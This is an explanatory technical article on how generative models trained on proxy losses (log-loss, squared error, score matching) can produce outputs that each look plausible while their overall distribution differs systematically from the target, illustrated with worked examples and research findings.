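# Training on proxy losses: how generated outputs can look right and still differ systematically from the target

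## Targets, training losses and metrics

A generative model is a computer program that produces new examples of some kind of data (text, images, sound, weather forecasts) after training on a large collection of existing ones. Training adjusts the program's internal numbers, called parameters, to make a quantity called the loss as small as possible. The loss is nearly always a stand-in for what the makers want. They want outputs that resemble real photographs or competent prose, but the loss has to be something a computer can calculate millions of times, such as the squared gap between a predicted number and a recorded one. Lowering the loss does not guarantee the outputs the makers want, and the shortfall can be hard to notice because each output may look right on its own while the outputs as a whole vary too little, come out too bright, or contain certain words far too often.

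Researchers usually state the aim precisely in terms of probability. A distribution specifies how often each possible output occurs. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025), a monograph on a class of models described below, starts from an unknown distribution that produced the data. The model has its own distribution, and training is meant to bring it close to the unknown one. The makers cannot inspect the unknown distribution directly, so they have to use a finite set of examples from it to estimate how close the model is. The target is the distribution that the makers want the model to reproduce. For some systems, such as chat assistants, they care less about matching a body of data than about how good the answers are, so the target is a quality of the output.

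The proxy loss is the simpler quantity that training minimises in place of the distance to the target. A metric is a number computed after training to judge the outputs. It may use the same formula as the loss, applied to fresh data, or an unrelated one. *Addressing the Loss-Metric Mismatch with Adaptive Loss Alignment* (2019) introduced the term "loss-metric mismatch" for losses that approximate the metric badly. Metrics can also conflict with each other. In *Beyond Surrogates*, Pu, Lian and Chen (2026) point to industrial systems in which gains on offline metrics do not lead to better performance with real users.

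Some of the most useful metrics are summary statistics, which are simple numbers computed over many outputs, such as an average, a variance, or how often a word appears. If a statistic differs from the target's value, the difference may be due to chance, just as ten tosses of a fair coin sometimes give seven heads. A systematic difference persists however many outputs one draws.

### Two families of model

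Language models, the systems behind chat assistants, write one token at a time, a token being a word or a fragment of one. Given the text so far, the network assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Software draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the network again. Multiplying the probabilities of successive tokens gives the probability of the entire text, so the model defines a distribution over whole documents even though it predicts only the next token. The usual loss is the log-loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next in a real text. This loss is close to zero when the model confidently predicts the right token, and large when it confidently predicts a wrong one. Even a perfect model has some average log-loss, because text is partly unpredictable. The excess over that minimum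 is the KL divergence, and since the minimum does not depend on the model, minimising the average log-loss also minimises the divergence.

Diffusion models, such as the image generators Stable Diffusion and DALL-E 2, work by removing noise. As *Generative Models* (2026) describes it, a fixed procedure repeatedly adds small amounts of random noise to a real image until only noise remains, and a network learns to reverse those steps. To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time. The network is trained by regression, usually with squared error as the loss, to estimate the noise in a noisy image. That estimate also supplies the score, the gradient of the log-probability density, which points from the noisy image towards more probable ones.

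### An example with two temperatures

Suppose tomorrow's temperature will be either 10 or 20 degrees, with equal probability, and nothing known today helps predict which. This distribution is the target. Its mean is 15 degrees, and its standard deviation, a measure of the typical distance from the mean, is 5 degrees.

If a model trained on squared error outputs a fixed number *a*, its expected loss is ½(*a* − 10)² + ½(*a* − 20)², which rearranges to (*a* − 15)² + 25. The minimum is at *a* = 15, where the forecast always misses by exactly 5 degrees and the loss is 25. Varying the output from day to day would only increase the expected loss, so a fully trained model outputs 15 every time.

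A second model samples from the target, outputting 10 or 20 with equal chance. Its output is independent of the actual weather, so the four combinations are equally likely. The forecast is right in two of them and off by 10 degrees in the other two, for a squared error of 100. The expected loss is therefore 50, double that of the first model, which never outputs a temperature that can occur.

| Model's output | Expected squared error | Expected absolute error | Mean | Standard deviation |
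|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 15 | 25 | 5 | 15 | 0 |
| Always 20 | 50 | 5 | 20 | 0 |
| 10 or 20, equal chance (the target) | 50 | 5 | 15 | 5 |

Of these models, the constant 15 would have the lowest squared error on fresh data, because the same output minimizes both this metric and the training loss. Comparing means would not reveal the problem either, because 15 is the correct mean. Comparing standard deviations would, since the constant's is 0 and the target's is 5.

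The factor of two does not depend on the particular numbers. Blau and Michaeli (2017), in *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff*, studied the restoration of damaged images and showed that drawing from the possible originals, each with its correct probability, has exactly twice the smallest achievable squared error. *Posterior-Mean Rectified Flow* (2024) notes that other methods can reach the right overall distribution with a smaller error. For example, if today's weather gave some hint about tomorrow's, one could stretch the best guesses away from their mean until their spread over many days matched the real spread. *A Theory of the Distortion-Perception Tradeoff in Wasserstein Space* (2021) shows that no such method has a smaller error than plain sampling exactly when every component of the outcome is either perfectly recoverable or not recoverable at all. The two temperatures are not recoverable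 at all, so 50 is the smallest squared error that any model with the right distribution can achieve.

A simulation in ordinary statistics has the same structure. In *Predicting missing values. A good idea?*, van Buuren (2026) deleted half the values of one variable and filled the gaps with either the best prediction or the best prediction plus random noise of the right size. When the other variables carried little information, the predictions had a mean squared error of 0.40 and the noisy values 0.80. Yet the predictions shrank the standard deviation of the completed data from 1.04 to 0.82 and cut the share of cases above the true 90th percentile from 10% to 5.4%. With the noisy values, both measures stayed almost exactly correct. The simulation is deliberately simple (linear relations, normal noise), which is also why its results can be compared with the true answers. Weather models trained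 on squared error show similar shrinkage on real data.

Diffusion models train on squared error but do not output averages, because they use the average only to choose the next small step. In the temperature example, a heavily noised value gives little information about the original temperature, so the best estimate is close to 15. As the noise decreases, the value drifts by chance towards one side, the estimate moves with it, and the process ends at 10 or 20. With exact estimates and small enough steps, the two outcomes occur equally often. Whether a loss does harm can therefore depend on how the procedure uses the resulting estimate.

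### Three causes of a hidden difference

The model forecasts a constant 15 because this wrong output has a lower loss than the right distribution. More data, a larger network and longer training will all bring the forecast closer to 15. Fixing the problem requires changing the loss or how the model turns its estimates into outputs.

Systematic error can also persist because the loss doesn't penalize it, as can happen with absolute error, the distance between forecast and outcome. Every fixed forecast from 10 to 20 has an expected absolute error of 5, and so does faithful sampling. Training on this loss neither creates the systematic error nor corrects it, and the result depends on incidental things such as the parameters' starting values or the order of the data. Exact ties are rare in practice. Much more often, the loss changes slightly. If a model gives 20 degrees a probability of 55% when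 the true probability is 50%, its expected log-loss rises from 0.693 to 0.698, less than 1%, but a count over a thousand sampled forecasts would show about 550 warm days instead of about 500.

The remaining cause is a mismatch between training and use. Suppose the true chance of 20 degrees is now 55%, and a model trained on log-loss has learned that probability exactly. If the forecasting software always takes the more probable value, it outputs 20 every day. The error comes from how the software uses the probabilities, since both they and the loss are sound. Blau and Michaeli show the same effect with images. They filled a grid with handwritten digits, leaving about one square in eleven blank, then added noise and replaced each square with its most probable original. As the noise increased, the share of blanks in the restored grid rose well above the true share. A mismatch can also arise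 when the training examples differ from the cases the model is later used on.

Real systems can combine all three. A language model may produce a word slightly too often or too rarely, which barely affects its log-loss, and a sampling rule that favours probable words may then enlarge the error.

### Wrong outputs and wrong distributions

Anyone who knows that only 10 and 20 occur can see from a single output that the forecast of 15 degrees is wrong. The equivalent error in images is blur, since, as Blau and Michaeli point out, an average of valid images need not be a valid image. If a model always forecasts 20, its only error is that it never forecasts 10, and no one could detect this by inspecting an individual output, because 20 is a possible temperature.

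Diefenbacher, Palacios Schweitzer and Kasieczka (2026), in *Generative Models and Statistical Validation*, a review for physicists, require that each output of a generative model be a plausible data point and, separately, that repeated outputs together approximate the target distribution. People are good at judging plausibility by eye but very poor at judging whether the outputs match the distribution. Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015), in *A note on the evaluation of generative models*, observe that a model may produce only a small fraction of all plausible images, and that nobody would discover this by looking at samples, because a person can look at only a vanishingly small fraction of the possible images.

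With only two possible answers the effect is easy to measure. *Failure to Mix* (2025) reports tests in which language models had to choose between options at prescribed rates. In one set of problems all the models gave answer A almost never when its prescribed share was below 50% and almost always when it was above. Either answer is acceptable on any one occasion. It takes a tally of many to see that the rates are wrong. (The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently.)

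### Goodhart's law, and why the subject is wider

Training on a proxy loss resembles the situation described by Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) starts from the popular version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". In that sentence, "target" means the number people try to improve, which corresponds to the proxy loss, not the target distribution.

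*Against Proxy Optimization*, by the philosopher Sven Neth, gives an example in which two goods, happiness and beauty, count equally towards true value, and limited resources force a trade-off between them. If the world starts with 3 units of each and someone maximises happiness alone because beauty is hard to measure, the result is about 4.25 units of happiness and no beauty, so true value falls from 6 to about 4.25. Starting from 2 units of each, the same process raises true value slightly, from 4 to about 4.25. Optimising a proxy is therefore harmful only in some cases, and El-Mhamdi and Hoang likewise prove that the damage depends on how often very large gaps between the measure and the goal occur.

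Goodhart's law could be stretched to cover the forecast of 15, since one of the four mechanisms that *Embedded Agency* (2019) lists for it requires only an imperfect correlation between proxy and goal. But a model can differ systematically from its target without any pressure on a measure. The insensitive loss, for example, does not respond to the error, so training does not correct it. Diefenbacher and colleagues list further sources of error: a network too limited to represent the target, too little data, imperfect optimisation and finite numerical precision. For example, models built from smooth transformations have trouble with a target that falls into separate clusters, and tend to leave some probability in the empty space between them. In the temperature example, that would mean an occasional forecast of 14 or 16. Theis and colleagues add that the choice of loss matters most when the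 model cannot match the target exactly, because different losses can then lead to very different answers. With unlimited data and a model that can match the target, most standard losses lead to the same answer.

### What different kinds of evidence can establish

A proof shows what must or can happen under its assumptions. The calculation with two temperatures, for example, proves what squared error rewards, but not how close a trained network comes to that optimum. An experiment that changes only the loss can show that the loss causes a difference, and how large the difference is, for the models and data tested. Comparisons of model outputs with human data measure a difference in systems that people use, but they seldom identify its cause, because such systems go through several stages of training and their makers disclose only some of them. The human sample may also represent the target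 poorly. A documented case from a deployed system shows that the problem occurs outside the laboratory but gives little evidence of how often, and the diagnosis usually comes from the company that built the system.

Statistical tests help to separate systematic differences from chance. Diefenbacher and colleagues caution that no model matches its target perfectly, so any test will find a difference given enough samples, and it is more useful to ask how large the difference is and where it lies. They also caution that no single test is best at finding every kind of difference, so a model can pass one test and fail another. Once a metric has exposed a difference, developers may start training on that metric. Experiments that do this can show whether the training removes the difference or only makes the metric unable to detect it.

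## Theory: what a good likelihood can leave unseen

The likelihood of a text under a language model is the probability the model assigns to it, and the logarithm of that probability is the log-likelihood. The log-loss is the negative of the log-likelihood. Its average over everything the target can produce is the cross-entropy, which researchers estimate from a large sample of real texts. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. A model that gave every real token a probability of 37% would have a loss of about 1 nat per token.

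Let *p*(*x*) be the probability of an output *x* under the target and *q*(*x*) its probability under the model. Then

cross-entropy = average of −ln *q*(*x*) = average of −ln *p*(*x*) + average of ln [*p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*)],

where all the averages run over outputs from the target. The average of −ln *p*(*x*) is the target's entropy, which is the loss a perfect model would have. The average of ln [*p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*)] is the KL divergence, which is zero only when the two distributions are identical. For the model that gave 20 degrees a probability of 55% instead of 50%, it is 0.698 − 0.693 = 0.005 nats.

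That subtraction works only because the example specifies the target distribution. Nobody knows the true probability of a real document, so nobody knows the entropy of real text, and the training loss gives only the sum of the entropy and the KL divergence. A model with a loss of 3.2 nats per token on human text could be 0.01 nats away from the target or 0.5. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Coverage Principle* that the KL divergence cannot in general be estimated. An exception is distillation, where a small model learns to imitate a larger one whose probabilities are available. The loss can still rank models tested on the same text, because the entropy cancels and the difference in loss equals the difference in KL divergence.

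### A model that emits noise 99% of the time

Even a small, known KL divergence per token would not guarantee good outputs. Theis and colleagues show this with a mixture that draws 1% of its outputs from a perfect model and 99% from a model that emits pure noise. The mixture gives any real text at least one hundredth of the probability that the perfect model gives it, so its loss on that text is higher by at most ln 100, about 4.6 nats, however long the text is. Over 500 tokens that is about 0.009 nats per token, or 0.3% of a loss of 3.2. Yet about 99 of every hundred samples from the mixture are noise. The effect is even stronger for images, because the losses of competing models can differ by thousands of nats on pictures of only 32 by 32 pixels.

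The loss barely changes because the combined model needs only a few real tokens to start predicting like the good model. Suppose the noise consists of random tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, so that each has a loss of 10.8 nats, while the good model averages 3.2 nats per token on real text. Before the first token, the odds are 99 to 1 that the text will be noise. Each real token then shifts the odds towards the good component by a factor of about 2,000. After two real tokens, the odds are typically about 40,000 to 1 against noise, and from then on the combined model predicts almost exactly as the good model does. Nearly all of the extra 4.6 nats therefore fall on the first token or two. Log-loss measures how well a model continues real text, so it barely reflects the noise that the combined model produces 99% of the time when it has to start a text itself.

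The same arithmetic applies if stored training images replace the noise. If a poor image model is mixed with 99% stored images, nearly all of its samples look real, and its log-likelihood again falls by at most 4.6 nats. Theis and colleagues conclude that likelihood and how samples look are largely independent when the data have many dimensions. They still defend likelihood for some purposes. A model that is 99% noise would still be good at filling in the missing part of a photograph, because the visible part identifies the good component, just as the first real tokens do in a text.

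The mixture example shows that an error that ruins almost every output can raise the loss only slightly, and smaller errors can raise it even less. It doesn't show that training produces such models, because the mixture was constructed by hand. The clean model still has the lower loss, and with enough data and a capable optimiser, training would remove the noise.

### What a small KL divergence guarantees

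A small enough KL divergence over whole outputs limits how far the model's rate for any event can be from the true rate. An event here is any yes-or-no property of an output, such as containing a certain word or stopping mid-sentence. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give the same event. By Pinsker's inequality, which *Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments* (2009) traces to a 1964 work by Pinsker, the KL divergence is at least twice the square of this distance. So if the KL divergence for a whole output is 0.02 nats, the distance is at most √(0.02/2) = 0.1, and the model's rate for any event is within ten percentage points of the true rate.

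A limit of ten percentage points is loose for rare events. If a word should appear in 1% of outputs, a direct calculation for that event shows that 0.02 nats allow the rate to rise to about 4.4%. Readers could notice a word that appears more than four times as often as it should, even though the model is well within the ten-point limit.

The guarantee becomes almost useless for long texts. The KL divergence for a whole text is exactly the sum, over its positions, of the average divergence in the next-token prediction. Xu, Yuan and Zhan (2026) use this chain rule to analyze next-token training in *Autoregressive Learning in Joint KL*. A model that is off by 0.01 nats per token is therefore off by 5 nats over 500 tokens. At 5 nats, Pinsker's inequality limits the gap in any rate to 1.58, which rules nothing out because probabilities cannot differ by more than 1. The Bretagnolle–Huber inequality,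 which is tighter above 1.594 nats (*On f-Divergences*, 2018), limits the gap to 0.997.

This limit could not be tightened much, because some models come close to it. *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (Braverman, Chen et al., 2019) describes a model that writes exactly like the target but has a small chance at each token of switching permanently to random words. If that chance is 1%, the model's loss on real text is only about 0.01 nats per token higher than the target's, because it gives each real token at least 99% of the correct probability. Yet more than 99% of its 500-token outputs will have switched to random words before the end.

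### The two directions of KL divergence

KL divergence is not symmetric. Log-loss training minimises the forward direction, which averages ln [*p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*)] over outputs from the target and grows large when the model gives too little probability to outputs the target produces. The reverse direction averages ln [*q*(*x*)/*p*(*x*)] over the model's outputs and grows large when the model produces outputs that the target rarely or never does.

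| Model | Forward KL (nats) | Reverse KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 or 20, equal chance (the target) | 0 | 0 |
| Always 20 | infinite | 0.69 |
| 10 or 20 with 45% each, 15 with 10% | 0.11 | infinite |

If only the two faulty models were available, minimising the forward KL divergence would lead to choosing the one that sometimes forecasts an impossible 15 degrees, and minimising the reverse would lead to choosing the one that never forecasts 10. Theis and colleagues found a similar difference when they fitted a single bell-shaped distribution to data that fell into several clusters. Minimising the forward KL divergence gave a broad curve with much of its probability in the empty space between clusters, whereas minimising either of two other measures of distance gave a curve that fitted only one cluster.

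Huszár (2015), in *How (not) to Train your Generative Model*, argued that likelihood is the wrong objective when a model's only purpose is to produce realistic samples. People judge such a model by its outputs, and Huszár assumes that an output seems worse the more it surprises the viewer. If the viewer has an accurate sense of what is natural, the surprise is −ln *p*(*x*), so training should minimise its average over the model's outputs. That alone would favour repeating the single most probable output, so Huszár also subtracts the model's entropy to reward variety. The result is the reverse KL divergence, which can't serve directly as a training loss because it requires the unknown *p*(*x*). Huszár instead proposed a family of measures between the two directions of KL divergence, which can be approximated by training a second network to tell real outputs from generated ones.

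In *Tailoring Language Generation Models under Total Variation Distance*, Ji, Ke and colleagues (2023) describe a similar problem in text. A flawed training example that has almost no probability under the model has a very large effect on the parameters, and fitting it also raises the probability of corrupted text. To reduce this effect, they multiply each token's log-loss by *q*/(*γ* + (1 − *γ*)*q*), where *q* is the model's probability for that token and *γ* is adjustable. With *γ* = 0.1, a token with a probability of 50% keeps about 91% of its weight and a token with a probability of 1% keeps about 9%. This discounts unusual but genuine wording as well as errors, though Ji and colleagues report better quality than likelihood training in translation, summarisation and long text, without a loss of diversity.

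The case against likelihood is weaker than it first appears. Huszár acknowledges that the choice of KL direction matters mainly when the model cannot match the target. Reverse KL can also penalize missing content only lightly, which is a problem for anyone who cares how often each kind of output occurs. A model that writes flawlessly but covers only half of what people write about, in the right proportions within that half, has a reverse KL divergence of just 0.69 nats per document. Training with reverse KL can therefore replace errors that readers can see in a single output with omissions that they can't.

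Chen and colleagues give a further reason to keep likelihood training. Developers often draw many answers from a trained model and keep the best one, or use reinforcement learning to make good answers more frequent. Both methods need the model to give good answers a reasonable probability at the start. Chen and colleagues measure how often an output from the target has less than 1/*N* of its proper probability under the model. They prove that likelihood training can keep this share small without the dependence on text length that affects KL divergence. In their experiments on a graph-reasoning task, the KL divergence after training grew in proportion to sequence length, while the share stayed the same. However, even the model that is 99% noise meets this standard for any *N* above 100. Someone who drew several hundred of its outputs and could recognise a good one would usually find one, but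 a user who drew a single output would almost always get noise.

### Human prefixes and the model's own

In the chain rule for KL divergence, the average at each position runs over prefixes from the target. Training also uses only these prefixes, since the model predicts each next token from the start of a text that a person wrote. During generation, however, it has to continue its own text. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias. Huszár describes how the model can produce an unlikely prefix that resembles nothing in the training data, have trouble recovering, and go on to produce seemingly random symbols.

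Scheduled sampling, a method from 2015, is meant to fix this by training the model partly on its own output. It replaces some tokens of a training text with tokens from the model, but still trains the model to predict the original next token. Huszár proved that this can teach the wrong distribution. Suppose half of all texts are "New York" and half are "Los Angeles". If the model's "Los" replaces the "New" of a training text, the method still rewards the model for predicting "York". When every first word comes from the model, the best strategy is to ignore it and give "York" and "Angeles" equal chances, so half of the outputs will be "New Angeles" or "Los York". Each word then has the correct frequency (the marginal distribution), but the combinations (the joint distribution) are wrong. With partial replacement, the optimum lies between this result and the true distribution. The method nevertheless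 contributed to the winning entry in a 2015 image-captioning competition, and Huszár suspected that its users had stopped training before the model reached the faulty optimum.

Exposure bias can be measured in distillation because the target is a model with known probabilities. *Beyond Next-Token Alignment* (2026) compares the student model's total divergence from its teacher with reference prefixes and with the student's own, using 1,000 held-out responses of more than 100 tokens. The gap between the two totals widened as the text grew longer. *DistillLens* (2026) expresses this gap as a percentage, where zero means the student diverges no more with its own prefixes than with the reference ones.

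Theorists disagree about whether such growth is inevitable. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) analyses how the chance of an acceptable output falls with length, assuming that later tokens never undo an earlier error. If each token independently had a 1% chance of a fatal error, fewer than 1% of 500-token outputs would contain no such error. In real text, however, a later sentence can often correct an earlier error. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) argues that error growth in practice is more likely to come from the architecture, the data or the optimisation than from a fundamental limit of next-token prediction.

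*Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) traces the problem to models that cannot represent the target. It measures error by Hellinger distance. When this distance is small, the model's average on any quality score between 0 and 1 cannot fall far below the target's. If some parameter setting reproduces the target exactly, log-loss training can reduce the distance at a rate that does not depend on text length. If no setting does, training may select a model whose squared distance from the target grows in proportion to text length, even when a much better setting exists. Every loss that sums per-token penalties has this weakness. Another estimation method avoids it in principle, but the computation is impractical.

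Xu and colleagues reply that the choice of distance produces this growth. In KL divergence over whole texts, log-loss training comes within a constant factor of the best available model at any length, apart from an error due to limited data. That error grows with length but shrinks as the data increase. This result is only limited reassurance about the rates of events, because the best available model's own divergence adds up over the tokens. Once that divergence reaches 5 nats, the rates would be unconstrained even if training found that model exactly.

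### Entropy drift in generated text

Braverman and colleagues devised a check that does not require the unknown entropy of human text. If a model matched its target, its average log-loss on its own writing, which is the model's entropy, would equal its average log-loss on human writing. They compared the two for four language models using perplexity, the exponential of the loss per word, which is roughly the number of plausible next words. Perplexity was higher on the generated text than on human text for all four models. The smallest increase was from 28.1 to 34.7. The largest was for GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, from 23.7 to 61.2, or almost 1 nat per word. The entropy rose as the generated text went on.

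Braverman and colleagues also proved that when a model gets the average of some quantity wrong, reweighting its outputs with a single adjustable parameter can correct the average and lower the log-loss. The log-loss falls by at least the squared gap divided by twice the quantity's largest possible variance. For an event whose rate is off by ten percentage points, this is 0.1²/(2 × 0.25) = 0.02 nats per output, the same figure as in Pinsker's inequality. Spread over 500 tokens, it is 0.00004 nats per token, which is too little to notice in a training log, although counting the event in a few hundred outputs would reveal the error. Exact reweighting requires a sum over all possible texts, so they used an approximation that looks one word ahead. In an older type of network, it lowered the perplexity of generated text by almost 20 points.

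In *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025) tested whether larger models drift less. They had four model families, from about 0.4 to 72 billion parameters, continue Wikipedia articles, stories and solutions to programming problems. The log-loss on human text stayed level or fell slightly from one position to the next, while the entropy of the generated text rose. On the articles and stories, it rose about as fast in large models as in small ones. At the rate of improvement that Cao and colleagues consider typical for text, reducing the gap between entropy and log-loss tenfold would take ten billion times as much data. For code, the gap shrank moderately with model size.

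Their explanation starts from rare words. A model that saw a token only once in training may go wrong after generating it, and human language always has more rare tokens to encounter. In a simplified model of this process, the chance of producing such a token scales as *m* to the power (1/*α* − 1), where *m* is the number of training examples and *α* measures how quickly word frequencies decline from common words to rare ones. For ordinary text, *α* is close to 1, so the chance barely falls as *m* grows. For code, *α* is about 1.5, which gives an exponent of about −0.33. The measured exponents are fairly close to these predictions, but with only three datasets the agreement is suggestive at best. The models also date from 2024 or earlier.

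Cao and colleagues mainly tested base models, which have had no training as assistants. Chat assistants can write long, coherent answers because their makers train them further and often use sampling rules that favour probable tokens. In the experiments, both instruction tuning (training on examples of requests and good answers) and a stronger preference for probable tokens lowered the entropy but raised the log-loss on human text, a sign that the models covered less of what people write. After instruction tuning, the largest models had too little entropy instead of too much. Cao and colleagues prove that the entropy can be corrected without raising the log-loss if one can accurately predict how much entropy each candidate token will lead to later in the text. Their procedure needs a separate predictor for every position and every token in the vocabulary, so they do not regard it as practical.

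## Theory: losses that barely register how often each kind of output occurs

Log-loss rises whenever a model produces some kind of output too often or too rarely, though often by too little to notice. Some other losses barely change however large that error is. The best-studied example is score matching, the idea behind diffusion training. A related weakness affected generative adversarial networks, the leading image generators before diffusion models.

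### Score matching

For a single number *x*, the score (the gradient of the log-probability density) is the slope of the log density. It is positive where the density rises, negative where it falls, and zero at a peak. For a bell curve with centre *c* and standard deviation 1, the log density is −(*x* − *c*)²/2 plus a constant, so the score is *c* − *x*.

Score matching trains a model to have the same score as the target. Its loss, the Fisher divergence, is half the squared difference between the two scores, averaged over data from the target. The target's score is unknown, but apart from a constant, the loss equals the average of ½*s*(*x*)² + *s*′(*x*), where *s* is the model's score and *s*′ is its slope. Both come from the model, so training examples are enough to estimate the average.

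The method also avoids a calculation that is usually impossible. Many models give each possible output a positive number, which becomes a probability density only after division by the total over all possible outputs. For images, that total is impossible to compute. Taking logarithms turns the division into subtracting a constant, which has no slope, so the total drops out of the score. For the same reason, the score can lose information about how much more probable one region is than another.

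### Two groups with reversed proportions

*Towards Healing the Blindness of Score Matching* (Zhang, Barber and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with an example credited to Wenliang and Kanagawa. The target draws 20% of its values from a bell curve centred at −5 and 80% from one centred at +5, both with standard deviation 1. The model has the same curves with the proportions reversed.

The score of such a mixture is −*x* + 5(*R* − *L*), where *L* and *R* are the probabilities that a value found at *x* came from the left or the right curve. At *x* = −3, *R* is less than one in a trillion for both mixtures, so both scores are 3 − 5 = −2. At *x* = 0 the two curves are equally high, so *L* and *R* equal the mixing proportions, and the score is 3 for the target and −3 for the model. This gap is large, but only about 3 target values in 100,000 fall within one unit of zero, and beyond that the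 scores differ by less than 0.002. The loss is therefore only about 0.00001.

A model with the right proportions but with its right-hand curve centred at 5.1 instead of 5 has a loss of 0.004, nearly 400 times that of the model with reversed proportions. KL divergence ranks the two errors the other way round, at 0.83 nats for the reversed proportions and 0.004 for the shifted curve. The reversal can also be detected by counting samples. Of 100 values from the target, about 20 fall below zero, give or take 4, compared with about 80 from the reversed model. The averages also differ, at +3 for the target and −3 for the reversed model.

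The scores agree because the model's density is four times the target's everywhere on the left and a quarter of the target's everywhere on the right. A constant factor adds a constant to the log density, which leaves the slope of the log density unchanged. The relative height of the two peaks affects the score only in the valley between them. *Learning deep kernels for exponential family densities* (2018) explains that score matching can therefore recover the proportions in principle if the valley contains some probability, but in practice there may be too few samples there. In this example, a training set of 100,000 values would most likely contain none within half a unit of zero. Zhang and colleagues prove that if the gap between the groups is empty, the loss is exactly zero whatever the model's proportions. *Generalised Bayesian Inference for Discrete Intractable Likelihood* (2022) found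 the same pattern with whole-number data, where a version of the loss identified the right proportion only when the two groups overlapped.

*Learning deep kernels* suggests sorting the data into clusters, fitting a model to each, and weighting each model by the number of samples in its cluster. The weights then come from a count, the same statistic that exposed the error. Zhang and colleagues instead fill the gaps between groups by mixing the data with values from one broad bell curve that covers all the groups, training on the mixture, and subtracting the broad curve afterwards. This cut the KL divergence from 3.52 to 0.17 on a test target with four separate bell curves, and from 0.22 to 0.01 on one with three concentric rings. Both targets were two-dimensional, however, and a single broad curve is unlikely to fill the gaps between different kinds of image.

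### Training at many noise levels

Langevin sampling, which follows the score of the noise-free data and adds random jolts, behaves almost identically for the two mixtures above, so its outputs may have the wrong proportions. Diffusion models also rely on scores, yet they often get the proportions right. Dennehy, Muthukumar and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion models recover accurate mixture weights despite score function insensitivity*, attribute this to training on noisy data. Diffusion models are trained to match scores at many noise levels, and the groups overlap at the middle levels.

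Suppose that one level multiplies every value by 0.2 and adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.98. The two centres move to −1 and +1, and each curve still has a standard deviation of 1. The noise does not change the proportions, but they now affect the score in places where data are common:

| Noise | Position | Target's density there | Target's score (20/80) | Model's score (80/20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
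| None | −5 (left centre) | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| None | 0 (midpoint) | 0.0000015 | 3.00 | −3.00 |
| None | +5 (right centre) | 0.32 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Middle level | −1 (left centre) | 0.12 | 0.70 | 0.07 |
| Middle level | 0 (midpoint) | 0.24 | 0.60 | −0.60 |
| Middle level | +1 (right centre) | 0.33 | −0.07 | −0.70 |

At this noise level, the loss for the reversed proportions is about 0.27, more than 20,000 times its value without noise. At the highest noise levels, the scores converge again because very little remains of the original values.

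Since generation runs from the most noise to the least, an output settles into one group or the other at the middle noise levels, as in the temperature example. The low-noise scores carry no information about the proportions, but this matters little because the output has already settled into a group by the time the groups separate.

Adding noise cannot add information about the proportions to the data, but Dennehy and colleagues point out that it can increase how much of that information the score carries. They prove that, under certain conditions, the best estimate of a proportion from slightly inaccurate scores at a middle noise level has at most half the worst-case squared error of the best estimate from noise-free scores.

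Luo and Hashemi (2026), in *Connecting Score Matching, Maximum Likelihood, and Expectation-Maximization in Mixed Linear Regression*, connect this to likelihood. They study data in which each observation follows one of two opposite linear trends, with unknown slopes and unknown shares. With suitable weights, the score-matching losses at all noise levels add up to the KL divergence between target and model, minus the divergence that remains at the noisiest level. For the reversed bell curves, the total would be close to 0.83 nats. With enough data, minimising such a total gives estimates as accurate as maximum likelihood, provided the remaining divergence is small enough. But at any single noise level, the training signal about the shares shrinks to zero as the trends move further apart.

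### The diffusion score sensitivity index

Dennehy and colleagues measure how strongly the diffusion loss responds to a wrong proportion. Let *γ*\* be the true proportion and *γ* a wrong one. The diffusion score sensitivity index is

index = smallest value, over all *γ*, of (diffusion loss when the model has *γ* instead of *γ*\*) / (*γ* − *γ*\*)².

Here the diffusion loss is a weighted average of the squared gap between the scores over all noise levels. Rearranging the definition gives a bound on the error:

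(*γ* − *γ*\*)² ≤ loss / index.

If the loss is 0.001 and the index is 0.4, the squared error is at most 0.0025, so the error is at most 0.05. A group that should make up 20% of outputs would then make up between 15% and 25%. If the index is 0.001, the same loss implies only that the squared error is at most 1, which is true of any two proportions.

For two bell-shaped groups nine standard deviations apart, Dennehy and colleagues calculate that the index stays above about 0.3 whatever the true proportion (they give both 0.27 and 0.37 as the minimum). They also prove a much weaker lower limit on the index for two bell-shaped groups in any number of dimensions. For an even split, with their usual settings and *γ* between 10% and 90%, this limit is about 0.0056, so a loss of 0.001 would allow an error of up to 0.42.

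The bound is also hard to use. It applies to the excess over a perfect model's loss, but the loss in a training log also includes an unknown constant, just as log-loss includes the unknown entropy of the text. The bound also assumes that the model's scores are those of a mixture of the same groups in some other proportion, but a real network can be wrong in many other ways. Finally, calculating the index requires the true proportion and the true scores, so for real data Dennehy and colleagues had to substitute a set of models they trained on known proportions.

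### How a noise schedule can bring the error back

A noise schedule sets how much the noise changes at each step, which determines how many steps fall at the middle noise levels where the proportions matter. If the sampler takes only a few large steps through those levels, the errors in each step can shift the proportions even when the scores are accurate. The schedule can also affect how dark or bright an image model's pictures can be.

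Dennehy and colleagues first tested this on bell-shaped groups in ten dimensions. They used the exact scores, so training errors could not affect the results, and generated samples in 100 steps with schedules altered to lower the index. As the index fell, the proportion of outputs in each group became more biased and more variable, but each group's centre and spread stayed accurate.

They then trained diffusion models on compressed versions of handwritten ones and eights, with ones making up 40% of the data. A separate classifier counted the ones and eights in the outputs. With the ordinary schedule, the share of ones was off by 1% of its true value. Sampling from the same trained model with a schedule that cut the index to a tenth raised this error to 31%, or about 12 percentage points. The digits looked about as good as before, so the change was visible only in the count.

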